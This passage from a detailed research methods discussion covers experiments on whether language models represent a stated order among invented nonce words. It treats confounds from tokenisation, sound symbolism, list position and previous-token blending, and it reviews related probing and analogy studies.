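$$A = (J_{\text{ordered}} - E_{\text{ordered}}) - (J_{\text{matched}} - E_{\text{matched}})$$

If length only adds a gap independent of order, the gap will be about the same size with or without a stated order, and A will be near zero. If length amplifies an effect of order, the gap will be larger when the preamble states the order, and A will be positive.

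The boundary advantage, Δρ, is a poor measure of the gap here because the smooth template fits badly when there is no order, which leaves the boundary template more room to improve on it. The extra distance between short and long words, divided by the average distance in each condition, is easier to compare across conditions.

The effects of letter count and token count need separate tests, using one list that adds letters while keeping the token count fixed and another that does the reverse. Cacioli proposes a related control that runs the same numerals through different tokenisers. This would hold the items constant, but a model normally works only with the tokeniser it was trained on, so the nonce-word control is easier to run.

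The two Llama models can only have learned that "10" is longer than "9" from their training text, where the nonce words don't appear. So even if the length jump had no effect in the nonce version, Llama could still have learned a difference between one-digit and two-digit numbers.

### Predictions to write down before the data

The next table gives the ordinal structure that each explanation would predict if it were the only one at work.

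| Source of the order | Numerals, no list | Nonce, no list | Nonce, matched list | Nonce, ordered list | Nonce, new assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Absent | Absent | Absent, unless list position is enough | Present | Follows the new ranks |
| Pretraining | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Surface form | Present | Only if spelling follows the ranks | Same as with no list | Same as with no list | Stays with the words |
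| Analysis | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present for any ranks supplied |

An overfitted probe is the clearest case for the last row, since it will fit even ranks that the model has never received.

Real results will probably combine rows. The most likely combination is ordinal structure in numerals and ordered nonce words, with little or none in the matched list. A researcher could then conclude that a stated order is enough to create ordinal structure in words without learned meanings. The researcher could not conclude that the order of the numerals also came from a prompt, because their carrier sentences didn't state one and different causes can produce similar lines.

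If the matched list scores as high as the ordered list, the claim about stated order fails, and list position is the better explanation. If the arrangement stays the same after the nonce words are reassigned, spelling is the likely cause and may also explain the result for numerals. If bare nonce words show ordinal structure on average over many random assignments, the analysis must contain an error, because an unselected RSA correlation averages zero.

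Numerals might also show the pattern while nonce words show it in no condition. This result could reflect pretraining, or the model may have failed to use the preamble. The unrelated nouns help test whether the preamble works. If they take up the stated order and the nonce words don't, it does, and the difficulty lies with the nonce words. If neither set takes it up, the experiment has not given the model an order.

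The researcher should also decide in advance how large an effect must be to count. With a fixed threshold, Gemma's two identical values in the digit-boundary study would have received the same verdict.

### Lost meaning or unfamiliar input

When a pattern weakens with nonce words, the lost part may have depended on meaning, or the pattern may have weakened because nonce words are strange input. They break into unusual sequences of tokens, which both the model and any probe trained on ordinary text may handle badly. Two earlier disputes were about this problem.

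Researchers have trained probes to recover the grammatical links between words from hidden states, and many took the probes' success as proof that models encode syntax. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained two such probes on ordinary English and tested them on "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. These sentences kept their grammatical structure, but invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A probe that relied only on grammar should have scored as well on them as on ordinary English.

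Both probes did worse on all three models tested: BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The share of correct links that one probe found fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. With the other probe, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words fell by 53%, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to its neighbour.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that the probes had been using meaning, but not that the models lacked syntax. The probes were trained on real words, so the drop in performance could be a weakness of the probes. A fairer test would also train them on Jabberwocky sentences, but that would have required more invented words than the 1,361 available. The same problem applies to ordinal structure. Training a probe on numerals and testing it on nonce words can't distinguish a change in the representations from a change in what the probe can decode. RSA avoids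 this particular problem because it has no trained part.

*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) used a milder control than earlier work. It made nonsense sentences in five languages by replacing each content word with another real word that occurs in the same grammatical setting. Probes kept most of their accuracy on these sentences, which Arps and colleagues take as evidence that the probes learn syntax independently of meaning.

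Unfamiliarity may explain part of the remaining loss. The nonsense was harder for models to predict than the original text, especially for models that read only from left to right, and probes also lost more accuracy on those models. However, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* that a word's predictability had little effect on whether a probe recovered its links to other words. The distance between the words and the depth of the sentence structure mattered much more. But an unexpected real word is still familiar to the model, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of unfamiliarity for invented words.

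*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) describes neurons that seemed to process grammars with the nested structure of human language, as opposed to artificial grammars based on word position. If those neurons merely responded to familiar text, they should overlap little with the neurons that matter for nonce-word sentences, but the overlap was substantial. The models' advantage on the nested grammars shrank with nonce words but didn't disappear, so familiarity explains at most part of that advantage.

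Nonce input can also make models' representations less alike. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, varied word meaning and sentence structure independently, using ordinary sentences, word lists, Jabberwocky sentences and lists of invented words. Models' distance matrices agreed less when either meaning or structure was missing, so a nonce-word result from one model is weak evidence about another.

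The other dispute concerned reasoning by analogy. In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on puzzles such as "if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" Critics suspected that the model was relying on its familiarity with the alphabet. When Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet in *Response* (2023), GPT-3 did poorly. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) explains the reasoning behind such tests: a general procedure should work about as well under unusual conditions, while one tied to the usual conditions should do worse.

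Lewis and Mitchell made the test more systematic by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, with seven alphabets for each number, and by adding alphabets made of symbols. People's accuracy stayed fairly steady across the alphabets, while the models' fell. Across all the puzzles, people got 75% right and GPT-4 got 45%. GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter in a new alphabet, so it could at least follow the listed order.

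Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued in their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that the shuffled puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of their puzzles unaided but did about as well as people when it could write and run code, which it used to find the letters' positions. The same system scored only 22.5% when told not to run code. GPT-4 correctly identified the interval between two letters 10.8% of the time.

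The experiment with code is strong evidence that much of the failure came from locating letters. This conflicts somewhat with GPT-4's success at naming the next letter, but naming the next item in a list is easier than judging the distance between two items, and the two teams used different versions of GPT-4.

Unfamiliar symbols do not always lower a model's accuracy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits in a set of pattern puzzles with symbols, and GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 81% to 79%. They left out the puzzles that depend on numerical order, because the symbols had none. Moving the blank space while keeping the digits cut accuracy to 48%. A change of format can therefore lower accuracy more than a change of symbols, which is another reason to keep preambles and carrier sentences identical across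 word types.

By late 2026, some models no longer showed this failure. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five newer models on Webb and colleagues' puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning effort, solved 99% of the puzzles with one-letter steps and 97% of those with two-letter steps. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 solved 59% and 30%, respectively. These scores don't show why the models differ.

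All the puzzles used one scrambled alphabet, beginning "x y l k w b", which Hodel and West had published in 2023, so it may be in newer models' training data. Nonce words and their ranks can also enter training data once a study publishes them, so a repeat of the experiment should use new words and a new assignment of ranks.

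## Making the nonce words

A researcher who needs 17 nonce words should begin with several hundred candidates. Some will turn out to be real words, and others won't match the rest in length or number of tokens.

### Generating candidates

The simplest method joins syllables. *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025) describes 5,000 words, each made from two syllables chosen at random from about 300 common English ones. This occasionally produces a real word. Another method changes the first consonant of a real word, as in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), which repeats Berko's plural test in four languages. These words are easy to pronounce, but each is one letter away from its source, so a model may treat it as a misspelling.

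In *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined 15 consonants and four vowels in a consonant–vowel–consonant–vowel pattern. Of the 3,600 possible words, 3,108 matched nothing in pronunciation dictionaries for English, French, Japanese and Korean. This method suits ordering experiments because every word has the same consonant–vowel pattern.

Many psychologists make nonce words with Wuggy, a program that alters parts of a real word's syllables while keeping letter sequences typical of the language. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) gave Wuggy 63,975 real words and took ten candidates for each.

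### Screening for real uses

Gupta and colleagues then compared the candidates with a dictionary and removed any that were within one edit of an entry, shared a stem with one or sounded the same as one. These are good rules, but dictionaries leave out many surnames, company names and technical terms. All four nonce words that Cacioli lists have such uses.

"Blicket" is a standard word in developmental psychology. In the blicket detector task, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000, children have to work out which objects are "blickets", the ones that switch on a machine when placed on top of it. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) refers to two decades of blicket studies, and researchers now give the task to language models too. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), Samiei, Yiu and colleagues called the objects "nexioms" to limit what participants could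 bring from the earlier research.

"Fenwick" is a surname, and a Fenwick tree is a data structure for computing running totals, named after Peter Fenwick, who described it in 1994. The word probably appears many times in the training data of a model trained on code. "Tazmo" is a Japanese maker of semiconductor equipment, profiled on the website of the trade association SEMI (*TAZMO Co., Ltd*). "Glorp" is the name of an alien-looking cat in internet memes, according to Know Your Meme. The cat pictures date from 2025, after the release of Cacioli's six models, but related "Zeep Glorp" memes go back to 2023.

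None of these uses gives a word a rank, so they don't undermine Cacioli's finding that a stated order can create ordinal structure. But they do mean that the words already had learned associations. For example, "Fenwick" may be closer to other surnames than to "blicket", and such differences in distance are unrelated to the assigned order.

A web search for the exact string would have caught all four. If a model's training data is public, a researcher can search the data itself. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gives this as a reason for using OLMo.

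### Words that split into several tokens

The remaining candidates should have the same number of letters and tokens. The researcher should count tokens with the word in its carrier sentence, because a preceding space can change how the tokenizer splits the word. Two words with equal token counts in one model may have unequal counts in another, so a study of several models needs either words that match in all of them or a separate list for each.

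The pieces a tokeniser makes from a nonce word also matter, because they can have meanings of their own. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) shows how GPT-4o's tokeniser divides invented Italian words. The tokeniser splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real Italian suffix meaning "small", but splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe". It also splits the English word "glisten" into "g" and "listen". A candidate with a piece such as "ten", "first" or "mini" is therefore unsuitable for an ordering experiment.

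Shared tokens can make unrelated words look similar. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by David Haslett in which language models overrated the similarity of items that shared a token. For example, the Chinese characters for "camel" and "tailbone" share a token but have no meaningful component in common.

When a word has several tokens, the researcher must choose which hidden state represents it. The last token is the natural default because only its hidden state can draw on the whole word. The alternative is to average the hidden states of all the word's tokens. The average depends less on any one token, but it includes hidden states computed before the model had processed the whole word.

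Suppose two words have two pieces each and share one. Suppose also that different pieces have vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. Before the first layer, the averages for the two words have a cosine similarity of ½, whichever piece they share:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{c},\ \mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c}) = \frac{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

If the researcher reads only the last piece, the similarity is 1 when the words share their ending and 0 when they share their beginning. Later layers blur these values by mixing in context. It is safest to use words with no pieces in common. The researcher can then run the main analysis on the last piece and repeat it with the average of the pieces. If the order appears in only one analysis, the result depends on whether the researcher uses the last piece or the average.

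### Associations from sound and word parts

Even a word that no one has used before can have associations. To study this, Gupta and colleagues trained a small neural network called SENSE to predict how strongly people associate a word with each of six senses and five parts of the body. The training data were ratings of about 34,000 English words and phrases. With BERT embeddings, the network's mean squared error was 0.016, compared with 0.028 for always predicting the average.

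They then applied SENSE to BERT's embeddings of invented words and selected the 12 with the highest predicted score for each sense or body part. "Crilollering", for example, scored highly for hearing. A group of 281 students saw seven words at a time and picked the three that best fitted a given sense or body part. Their choices correlated significantly with SENSE's predictions for six of the 11, with correlations ranging from 0.43 for the hand and arm to 0.73 for interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The correlations for touch, smell, the foot and leg, the head and the mouth were not significant.

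BERT's embeddings of invented words therefore contain some associations that people share. The correlations would probably be lower for an ordinary set of nonce words, because Gupta and colleagues chose words with extreme predicted scores. Some of the associations may come from familiar endings that passed the screening. For example, "caeduseousness", which scored highly for interoception, ends in "-ness".

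Size is a bigger risk, because small-to-large is itself an order and SENSE doesn't measure it. In 1929 the linguist Edward Sapir found that people expect a made-up word with "a" to refer to something bigger than the same word with "i". Zhao (2026), in *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The models rated 8,714 invented words, in pairs such as "brev" and "brov" that differ in one letter. They associated "i" with small and light things and "o" with large and heavy ones. Across the ten possible pairs of vowels, the difference in tongue height correlated at −0.97 with the difference in rated size. So a list that runs from words with "i" through "e" to "o" could already have an order before the experimenter states one.

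The effect may be weaker in the models whose internals researchers usually study. The three models' individual ratings predicted people's choices on 72 to 79% of items, compared with 66% for the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and 56% for OLMo 2 13B, whose ratings were too inconsistent to show any pattern.

Models could pick up such associations from ordinary vocabulary. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Probing Cross-Family Sound Symbolism in 27 Languages*, trained simple classifiers to tell adjectives meaning "small" from adjectives meaning "large" by their sounds. Among the common vowels, "i" predicted "small" and "o" predicted "large". But the signal is faint. Classifiers trained only on the languages least similar to the one tested were right 52 to 56% of the time, with chance at 50%.

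Jeong and colleagues looked for the association inside Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts text and audio. When the model had to choose between "big" and "small", it directed more attention from the sound "a" to "big" and from "i" to "small". Across all the meanings tested, the fitting option received 52.3% of the attention for invented words in phonetic spelling, where 50% would mean no preference. This small preference could be an overestimate, because Jeong and colleagues counted only questions the model answered correctly, and a model may attend more to the answer it is about to give.

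Chen and colleagues found evidence against a general sensitivity to word parts. They asked five language models which of two invented Italian words was closer in meaning to a real one. The models' answers matched people's choices 48.5 to 58.8% of the time, and only one model, with one of the two prompts, did significantly better than chance. The older embedding model fastText, which builds a word's vector from all its overlapping letter sequences, matched people's choices 66.3% of the time. These results are compatible with the finding about size, since a direct question about size tests a stronger and simpler association than this task does.

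These studies measured answers, ratings and attention, not distances between hidden states, so they don't show how much sound symbolism would affect an ordering experiment. But the researcher can easily guard against it by using the same vowels in every word or spreading different vowels evenly across the ranks.

### A false order from six words

The invented words "zubnol", "kivnol", "tesnol", "wemdap", "fosdap" and "ligdap" all have six letters. If the tokeniser splits each into two pieces of three letters, three words share the piece "nol" and three share "dap". With the averages and right-angled vectors described above, two words are at a cosine distance of 0.5 if they have the same ending and 1 if they don't, even though the model has no information about order.

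The next table gives the Spearman correlation between these distances and the rank template for three assignments.

| Assignment | Ranks of the "-nol" words | Ranks of the "-dap" words | Correlation with rank template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | +0.68 |
| Mixed | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 4, 6 | −0.03 |
| Alternating | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 6 | −0.29 |

The grouped assignment produces a convincing but false order because words with nearby ranks tend to share an ending. There are ten ways to divide the six ranks between the two endings, so a random assignment has a 1 in 10 chance of being the grouped one.

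The same assignment also produces a false category boundary. A boundary template that adds a jump of two ranks between the third and fourth words has a correlation of 0.86. The boundary advantage is therefore 0.18, about twice the largest value Cacioli found for real numbers at 10, although the two templates have different scales.

### Drawing assignments and validating the set

To avoid such accidents, the researcher can build a distance matrix for each surface property and correlate it with the rank template before running the model. The properties should include length, edit distance, shared pieces, vowels and alphabetical position. Alphabetical position is easy to overlook, but language models learn the alphabet well and may detect alphabetical order in a list. The researcher then rejects any assignment of words to ranks for which one of these correlations exceeds a preset limit, such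 as 0.1 in either direction. Any later significance test that shuffles the ranks must apply the same limit to the shuffled assignments.

The experiment should use many of the assignments that pass, so that the result doesn't depend on one chance pairing of words and ranks. Random shuffles work better than moving every word up one rank at a time, which gives each word every rank but keeps most neighbouring words next to each other. Reversing an assignment doesn't help in RSA, because it leaves the size of every difference in rank unchanged.

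The last step is to run the words in the no-order condition. A correlation near zero is not enough to validate them, because the mixed assignment above has a correlation of −0.03 even though its words form two tight groups. Researchers should therefore inspect the distance matrix for clusters, unusually close pairs and words far from all the others, and compare it with the words' surface properties. They should make any replacements before running the ordered condition, so that its result can't influence the choice of words.

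### Alternatives to invented words

Invented words are not the only items without a learned rank. Each alternative removes some problems and adds others.

| Items | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words | No established meaning; usable in any model | Several tokens; associations from sound and word parts |
| Unrelated real words | Familiar input, often a single token | Their meanings already have an arrangement |
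| Rare or reserved tokens | A single token; reserved ones have no ordinary spelling | The model has had little or no training on them |
| Sampled vectors | No spelling; precise control over their properties | Requires access to the model's weights; cannot test effects of spelling |

Reserved tokens are spare vocabulary entries that developers leave for later use. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) similarly uses artificial tags instead of words like "wug", because pieces of real words could give a model grammatical clues. But an unused token's vector may be unlike that of any real word, so a model's failure to learn the order might only reflect the strange input.

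A researcher can avoid this by replacing the reserved token's embedding with a more realistic vector. Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* to study how models choose between "a" and "an". They calculated the mean and covariance of the embeddings of about 9,000 real tokens in each of three small models, then drew 500 new vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance.

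They validated the vectors by measuring each vector's distance to the centroid of the real tokens and its cosine similarity to the nearest item in the vocabulary. For real tokens, they excluded the token itself when finding the nearest item.

| Model | Distance to centroid, real | Distance to centroid, sampled | Nearest similarity, real | Nearest similarity, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.111 | 1.114 | 0.684 | 0.226 |
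| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.068 | 1.069 | 0.686 | 0.169 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.717 | 0.242 |

Kim and Lee conclude that the sampled vectors resemble real tokens without copying any of them. The match in distance is weak evidence of resemblance, because the average squared distance to the centroid depends only on the covariance, which the two sets share, so the method nearly guarantees it. The low similarities show that the vectors are new, but also that they differ from real words, which usually have a close neighbour.

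The models' choice of article is better evidence that the vectors work. Kim and Lee had found a direction in the embeddings that separates tokens beginning with a vowel sound from those beginning with a consonant sound. When they changed only a sampled vector's position along that direction, the models switched from "a" to "an" before it.

An ordering experiment could adapt the method by giving each item its own reserved token and removing any direction that the researcher has linked to size. Sampled vectors would then be a good second test alongside invented words. If the model's representations reflect the stated order in both tests, spelling cannot explain the result.

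## Giving the model an order

In the ordered condition, a preamble gives the model the ranks of the nonce words. The preamble can take several forms, and each can produce an ordered pattern for reasons unrelated to rank. The table shows four preambles for five nonce words, with "glorp" ranked lowest and "dufra" highest.

| Method | Sample preamble | Confound | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| List in order | "From smallest to largest: glorp, mivvet, sarnu, pelkod, dufra." | Rank equals position in the text | Add a reversed list |
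| Rank statements, shuffled | "Sarnu is 3. Dufra is 5. Glorp is 1. Pelkod is 4. Mivvet is 2." | The words may take on the geometry of the numerals | Use numbers away from digit boundaries |
| Neighbouring pairs, no stated order | "sarnu pelkod, mivvet glorp, dufra pelkod, sarnu mivvet, …" | Blending of adjacent words can create the pattern | Measure the words in separate carrier sentences |
| Adjacent comparisons, shuffled | "Sarnu is smaller than pelkod. Glorp is smaller than mivvet. …" | Words with neighbouring ranks share a sentence, and the end words appear less often | Present the same pairs without a comparison |

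The preamble in Cacioli's digit-boundary study may have listed the words in order or paired them with numerals, so Phi's close match to the rank template could reflect either the words' positions in the list or the numerals.

### Position in a list

When a preamble lists the words from smallest to largest, the word with rank 3 is also the third word listed, so a model that tracks only the order of mention would still produce a convincing line.

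Models keep track of the order in which a prompt introduces items. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave models texts that listed the contents of seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, ...") and ended with "Box Z contains the". They examined the hidden state of the box's name in this last phrase. A nonce word in a carrier sentence likewise repeats a word from earlier in the prompt.

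In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction in these hidden states followed the order in which the text mentioned the boxes. When Dai and colleagues moved the first box's hidden state one step along this direction, the model tended to answer with the second box's contents. When they moved it two steps, the model tended to answer with the third box's contents, though some answers repeated or skipped a box.

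The direction tracks order of mention, not the number of tokens before the word. Dai and colleagues added filler such as "I will find out that" to the start of the text, which moved every box to a later token position but left their order unchanged. The length of the filler had almost no correlation with position along the direction. The direction also remained when the text mentioned boxes and objects without saying which object was in which box. A note that a list is "in no particular order" is therefore unlikely to stop a model from tracking list position, so the matched list needs its own measurement.

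This tracking is less precise in long lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 linked groups of words, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They transferred hidden states between prompts to find what the models used to retrieve an answer. In Gemma 2 2B, position almost fully determined the answer for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There the model relied more on the words themselves, and many of its other answers came from groups near the correct one.

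Zhou (2026) found a position code that works across different texts in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*. Zhou gave three models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", and measured how the hidden state at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Zhou then averaged this change over many lists and added the average to the hidden state for a new list with different names and foods. With lists of four facts, Qwen2.5 7B then gave the answer at the intended position 84% of the time, Gemma 3 4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 36%. Adding random changes of the same size almost never produced the intended answer.

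The code represents the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact, and the hidden state for a question about Carol matched the second position at least 96% of the time. The codes for later positions were closer together than those for earlier ones. When Zhou computed the change from a bare list of names, the change selected the intended fact at most 3.9% of the time, so models may encode a bare list of nonce words differently from a list of statements about them.

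These results suggest that if list position produced the line, its ends would be well separated and its middle or later part crowded. But Gur-Arieh et al. and Zhou studied the end of the prompt, not the listed words, so the pattern in a carrier sentence could differ.

### Shuffled and reversed lists

Shuffling breaks the link between rank and position, but it works only if the preamble gives the order in some other way, such as through rank statements or comparisons. A single shuffle isn't enough because it gives each word a new fixed position. As with the matched list, the researcher should reshuffle the statements before every carrier sentence.

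Using more shuffles brings the words' average positions closer together. In a list of 17, a random position has a standard deviation of √((17² − 1)/12), or about 4.9 places. Averaging over four shuffles reduces this to 2.4 places, and averaging over 100 reduces it to about 0.5. A more efficient method is to shuffle the statements once and then rotate them, moving the first statement to the end each time. Across the 17 rotations, every word is in every position once, so all the average positions are equal. Repeating this with several starting shuffles also varies which words are next to each other.

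Shuffling a plain list changes the order it gives, but a researcher can reverse the list: "From largest to smallest: dufra, pelkod, sarnu, mivvet, glorp". For RSA, the researcher should average each word's hidden states over both lists before computing distances, because a reversed list analysed by itself doesn't help, just as a reversed assignment doesn't.

Suppose f(p) is the part of the hidden state that encodes position p in a list of n words. The word with rank r is at position r in one list and n + 1 − r in the other, so its average contains

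$$\frac{f(r) + f(n+1-r)}{2}$$

If f changes by equal steps, this is the same for every word, so the effect of position cancels out. If the steps are unequal, some effect of position remains, but it is identical for ranks r and n + 1 − r. That effect would place "glorp" and "dufra" at the same point, whereas a representation of rank would place them furthest apart. One weakness of reversal is that the same words are adjacent in both lists.

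### Ranks stated as numbers

Shuffled rank statements avoid the problem of list position but introduce numerals. In "glorp is 4", the "4" can't affect the first "glorp", which comes before it. But when "glorp" appears again in the carrier sentence, the model can retrieve the "4" and add information about it to the hidden state. The nonce words could then form a line because numerals already form one.

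The nonce words could also acquire the numerals' jump at 10, which would fall between the sixth and seventh words. Cacioli found only a very small boundary advantage for ordered nonce words, so if the preamble in that study used numerals, little of their jump carried over to the words.

The researcher can test for this by changing the numbers and keeping the words in the same order:

| Numbers for the 17 words | Where the digit count changes | First step ÷ last step on a log scale |
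|---|---|---|
| 4 to 20 | Between the 6th and 7th words | 4.4 |
| 7 to 23 | Between the 3rd and 4th words | 3.0 |
| 21 to 37 | Nowhere | 1.7 |

A gap comes from the numerals if it moves from the sixth word to the third and then disappears, but more likely comes from the words or their ranks if it stays in place.

The last column provides another check. If the nonce words have the same compressed spacing as the numerals, the compression should be strong for 4 to 20 and much weaker for 21 to 37. If the model represents only rank, the spacing should be similar for both ranges. Models that store numbers digit by digit could still show a gap in the 21 to 37 range between the ninth and tenth words, where the tens digit changes.

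### Neighbouring pairs with no stated order

A prompt can also convey an arrangement without any words for order. Park and colleagues arranged unrelated words in a square grid and a honeycomb, as well as the ring of neighbouring pairs. For the main grid experiment, they placed 16 words at random on a 4-by-4 grid and generated a random walk, a sequence in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. The prompt contained only the words in this sequence, such as "apple bird milk sand sun".

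They averaged each word's hidden states over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which the averages vary most. As the prompt grew longer, the plot came to resemble the grid. To measure this without relying on a plot, they used Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between neighbours in the arrangement:

$$E = \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} \lVert \mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j \rVert^2$$

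Energy is low when neighbouring words have similar hidden states. It would also be low if every word had the same hidden state, so Park and colleagues repeated the analysis after standardising the hidden states. The results were similar but noisier.

They scored the model's predictions by the total probability it gave to valid next words. Energy reached its minimum shortly before this score began to rise quickly. They took this as evidence that the model first learns the arrangement and then uses it to predict.

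They also considered whether the model was just copying words that had followed the current word earlier in the prompt. A perfect copier needs to have seen a word only once. On a ring of 50 words, 100 random draws include any given word with a probability of 0.87, so a perfect copier's score would rise early. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose slowly at first and then much faster, which didn't match the curve for a perfect copier or for one that needs to see a word twice. This rules out a perfect copier, but not a model that copies imperfectly and improves as examples accumulate.

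With the scrambled weekdays, the model still learned to predict the new neighbours well, even though the calendar ring dominated the plot. The new ring was in the third and fourth principal components, so a researcher who looked at only the first two would have missed it. Nonce words have no calendar order, but clusters based on spelling could dominate the first components in the same way.

### Blending with the previous word

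Arditi proposed a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). An induction circuit is a well-known copying mechanism made from two kinds of attention head, which are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Previous-token heads copy information from each token to the next. Induction heads then find what followed the current word earlier in the text. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple". In a random walk on the grid, every such prediction is a valid neighbour.

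Arditi reproduced the grid experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and set the output of selected heads to zero. The table gives the approximate score for valid next words at the end of a long prompt.

| Heads removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
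| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Removing 32 induction heads lowered the score to 0.40 but did not eliminate the grid, so the grid is not enough for good predictions. The grid disappeared when Arditi removed 32 previous-token heads, which blend each word with the one before, so it depends on those heads.

In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour. Averaging a word's hidden states over many appearances therefore gives roughly the word itself plus the average of its neighbours. Arditi tested whether this could create a grid by assigning each of the 16 words a random vector of 4,096 numbers and applying one averaging step:

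$$\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_i = \mathbf{e}_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \mathbf{e}_j$$

Here N(i) is the set of neighbours of word i. The first two principal components showed no arrangement before the step and a clear grid after it.

The five nonce words show how this works on a line. Suppose their initial vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so every pair is equally far apart. The averaging step gives:

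$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{glorp} &= \mathbf{e}_1 + \mathbf{e}_2\\
\text{mivvet} &= \tfrac12\mathbf{e}_1 + \mathbf{e}_2 + \tfrac12\mathbf{e}_3\\
\text{sarnu} &= \tfrac12\mathbf{e}_2 + \mathbf{e}_3 + \tfrac12\mathbf{e}_4\\
\text{pelkod} &= \tfrac12\mathbf{e}_3 + \mathbf{e}_4 + \tfrac12\mathbf{e}_5\\
\text{dufra} &= \mathbf{e}_4 + \mathbf{e}_5
\end{aligned}
$$

| Steps apart | Distance before | Distance after |
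|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 at the ends, 1.00 in the middle |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

The distances now increase with every step, and their Spearman correlation with the rank template is 0.97. The Dirichlet energy falls from 8 to 3, while the sum of squared distances over all ten pairs rises from 20 to 21.5. The words are now ordered but no closer together overall, and nothing in the calculation represents size or rank.

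However, one averaging step captures order only over short distances. In a line of 17 words, all pairs of interior words three or more steps apart end up at the same distance, and the correlation with the rank template is only about 0.72. A much higher correlation for a long list requires something more, possibly repeated averaging.

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer in which each layer averages a word's representation with those of its neighbours. Repeated averaging weakens patterns that change abruptly between neighbours and preserves those that change gradually. On a line, the most gradual pattern runs from one end to the other. The theory also explains that energy falls without reaching zero because the gradual patterns remain. It assumes a particular form of attention, which Yang and colleagues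 found covers more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

Arditi acknowledges several limits. Real attention heads transform the information they copy, whereas the toy model just adds it. The experiments covered only the 4-by-4 grid. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many words. Yang and colleagues' theory may help explain this delay, because it predicts that each word's representation becomes less noisy as the prompt grows.

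It is also unclear whether the grid is only a by-product. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, the blogger jackransome removed a three-dimensional subspace containing most of the grid, and the score fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. The model therefore uses information in that subspace to predict the next word, though this information could be about neighbours rather than the grid's overall shape. Lepori and colleagues found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) that models had difficulty using such representations later.

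Each of Park and colleagues' words is a single token, so the previous token is the previous word. A nonce word usually has several tokens, so the token before its last piece belongs to the same word. Commas separate the words further. Using nonce words should therefore help by weakening simple previous-token blending, although other attention heads can attend further back.

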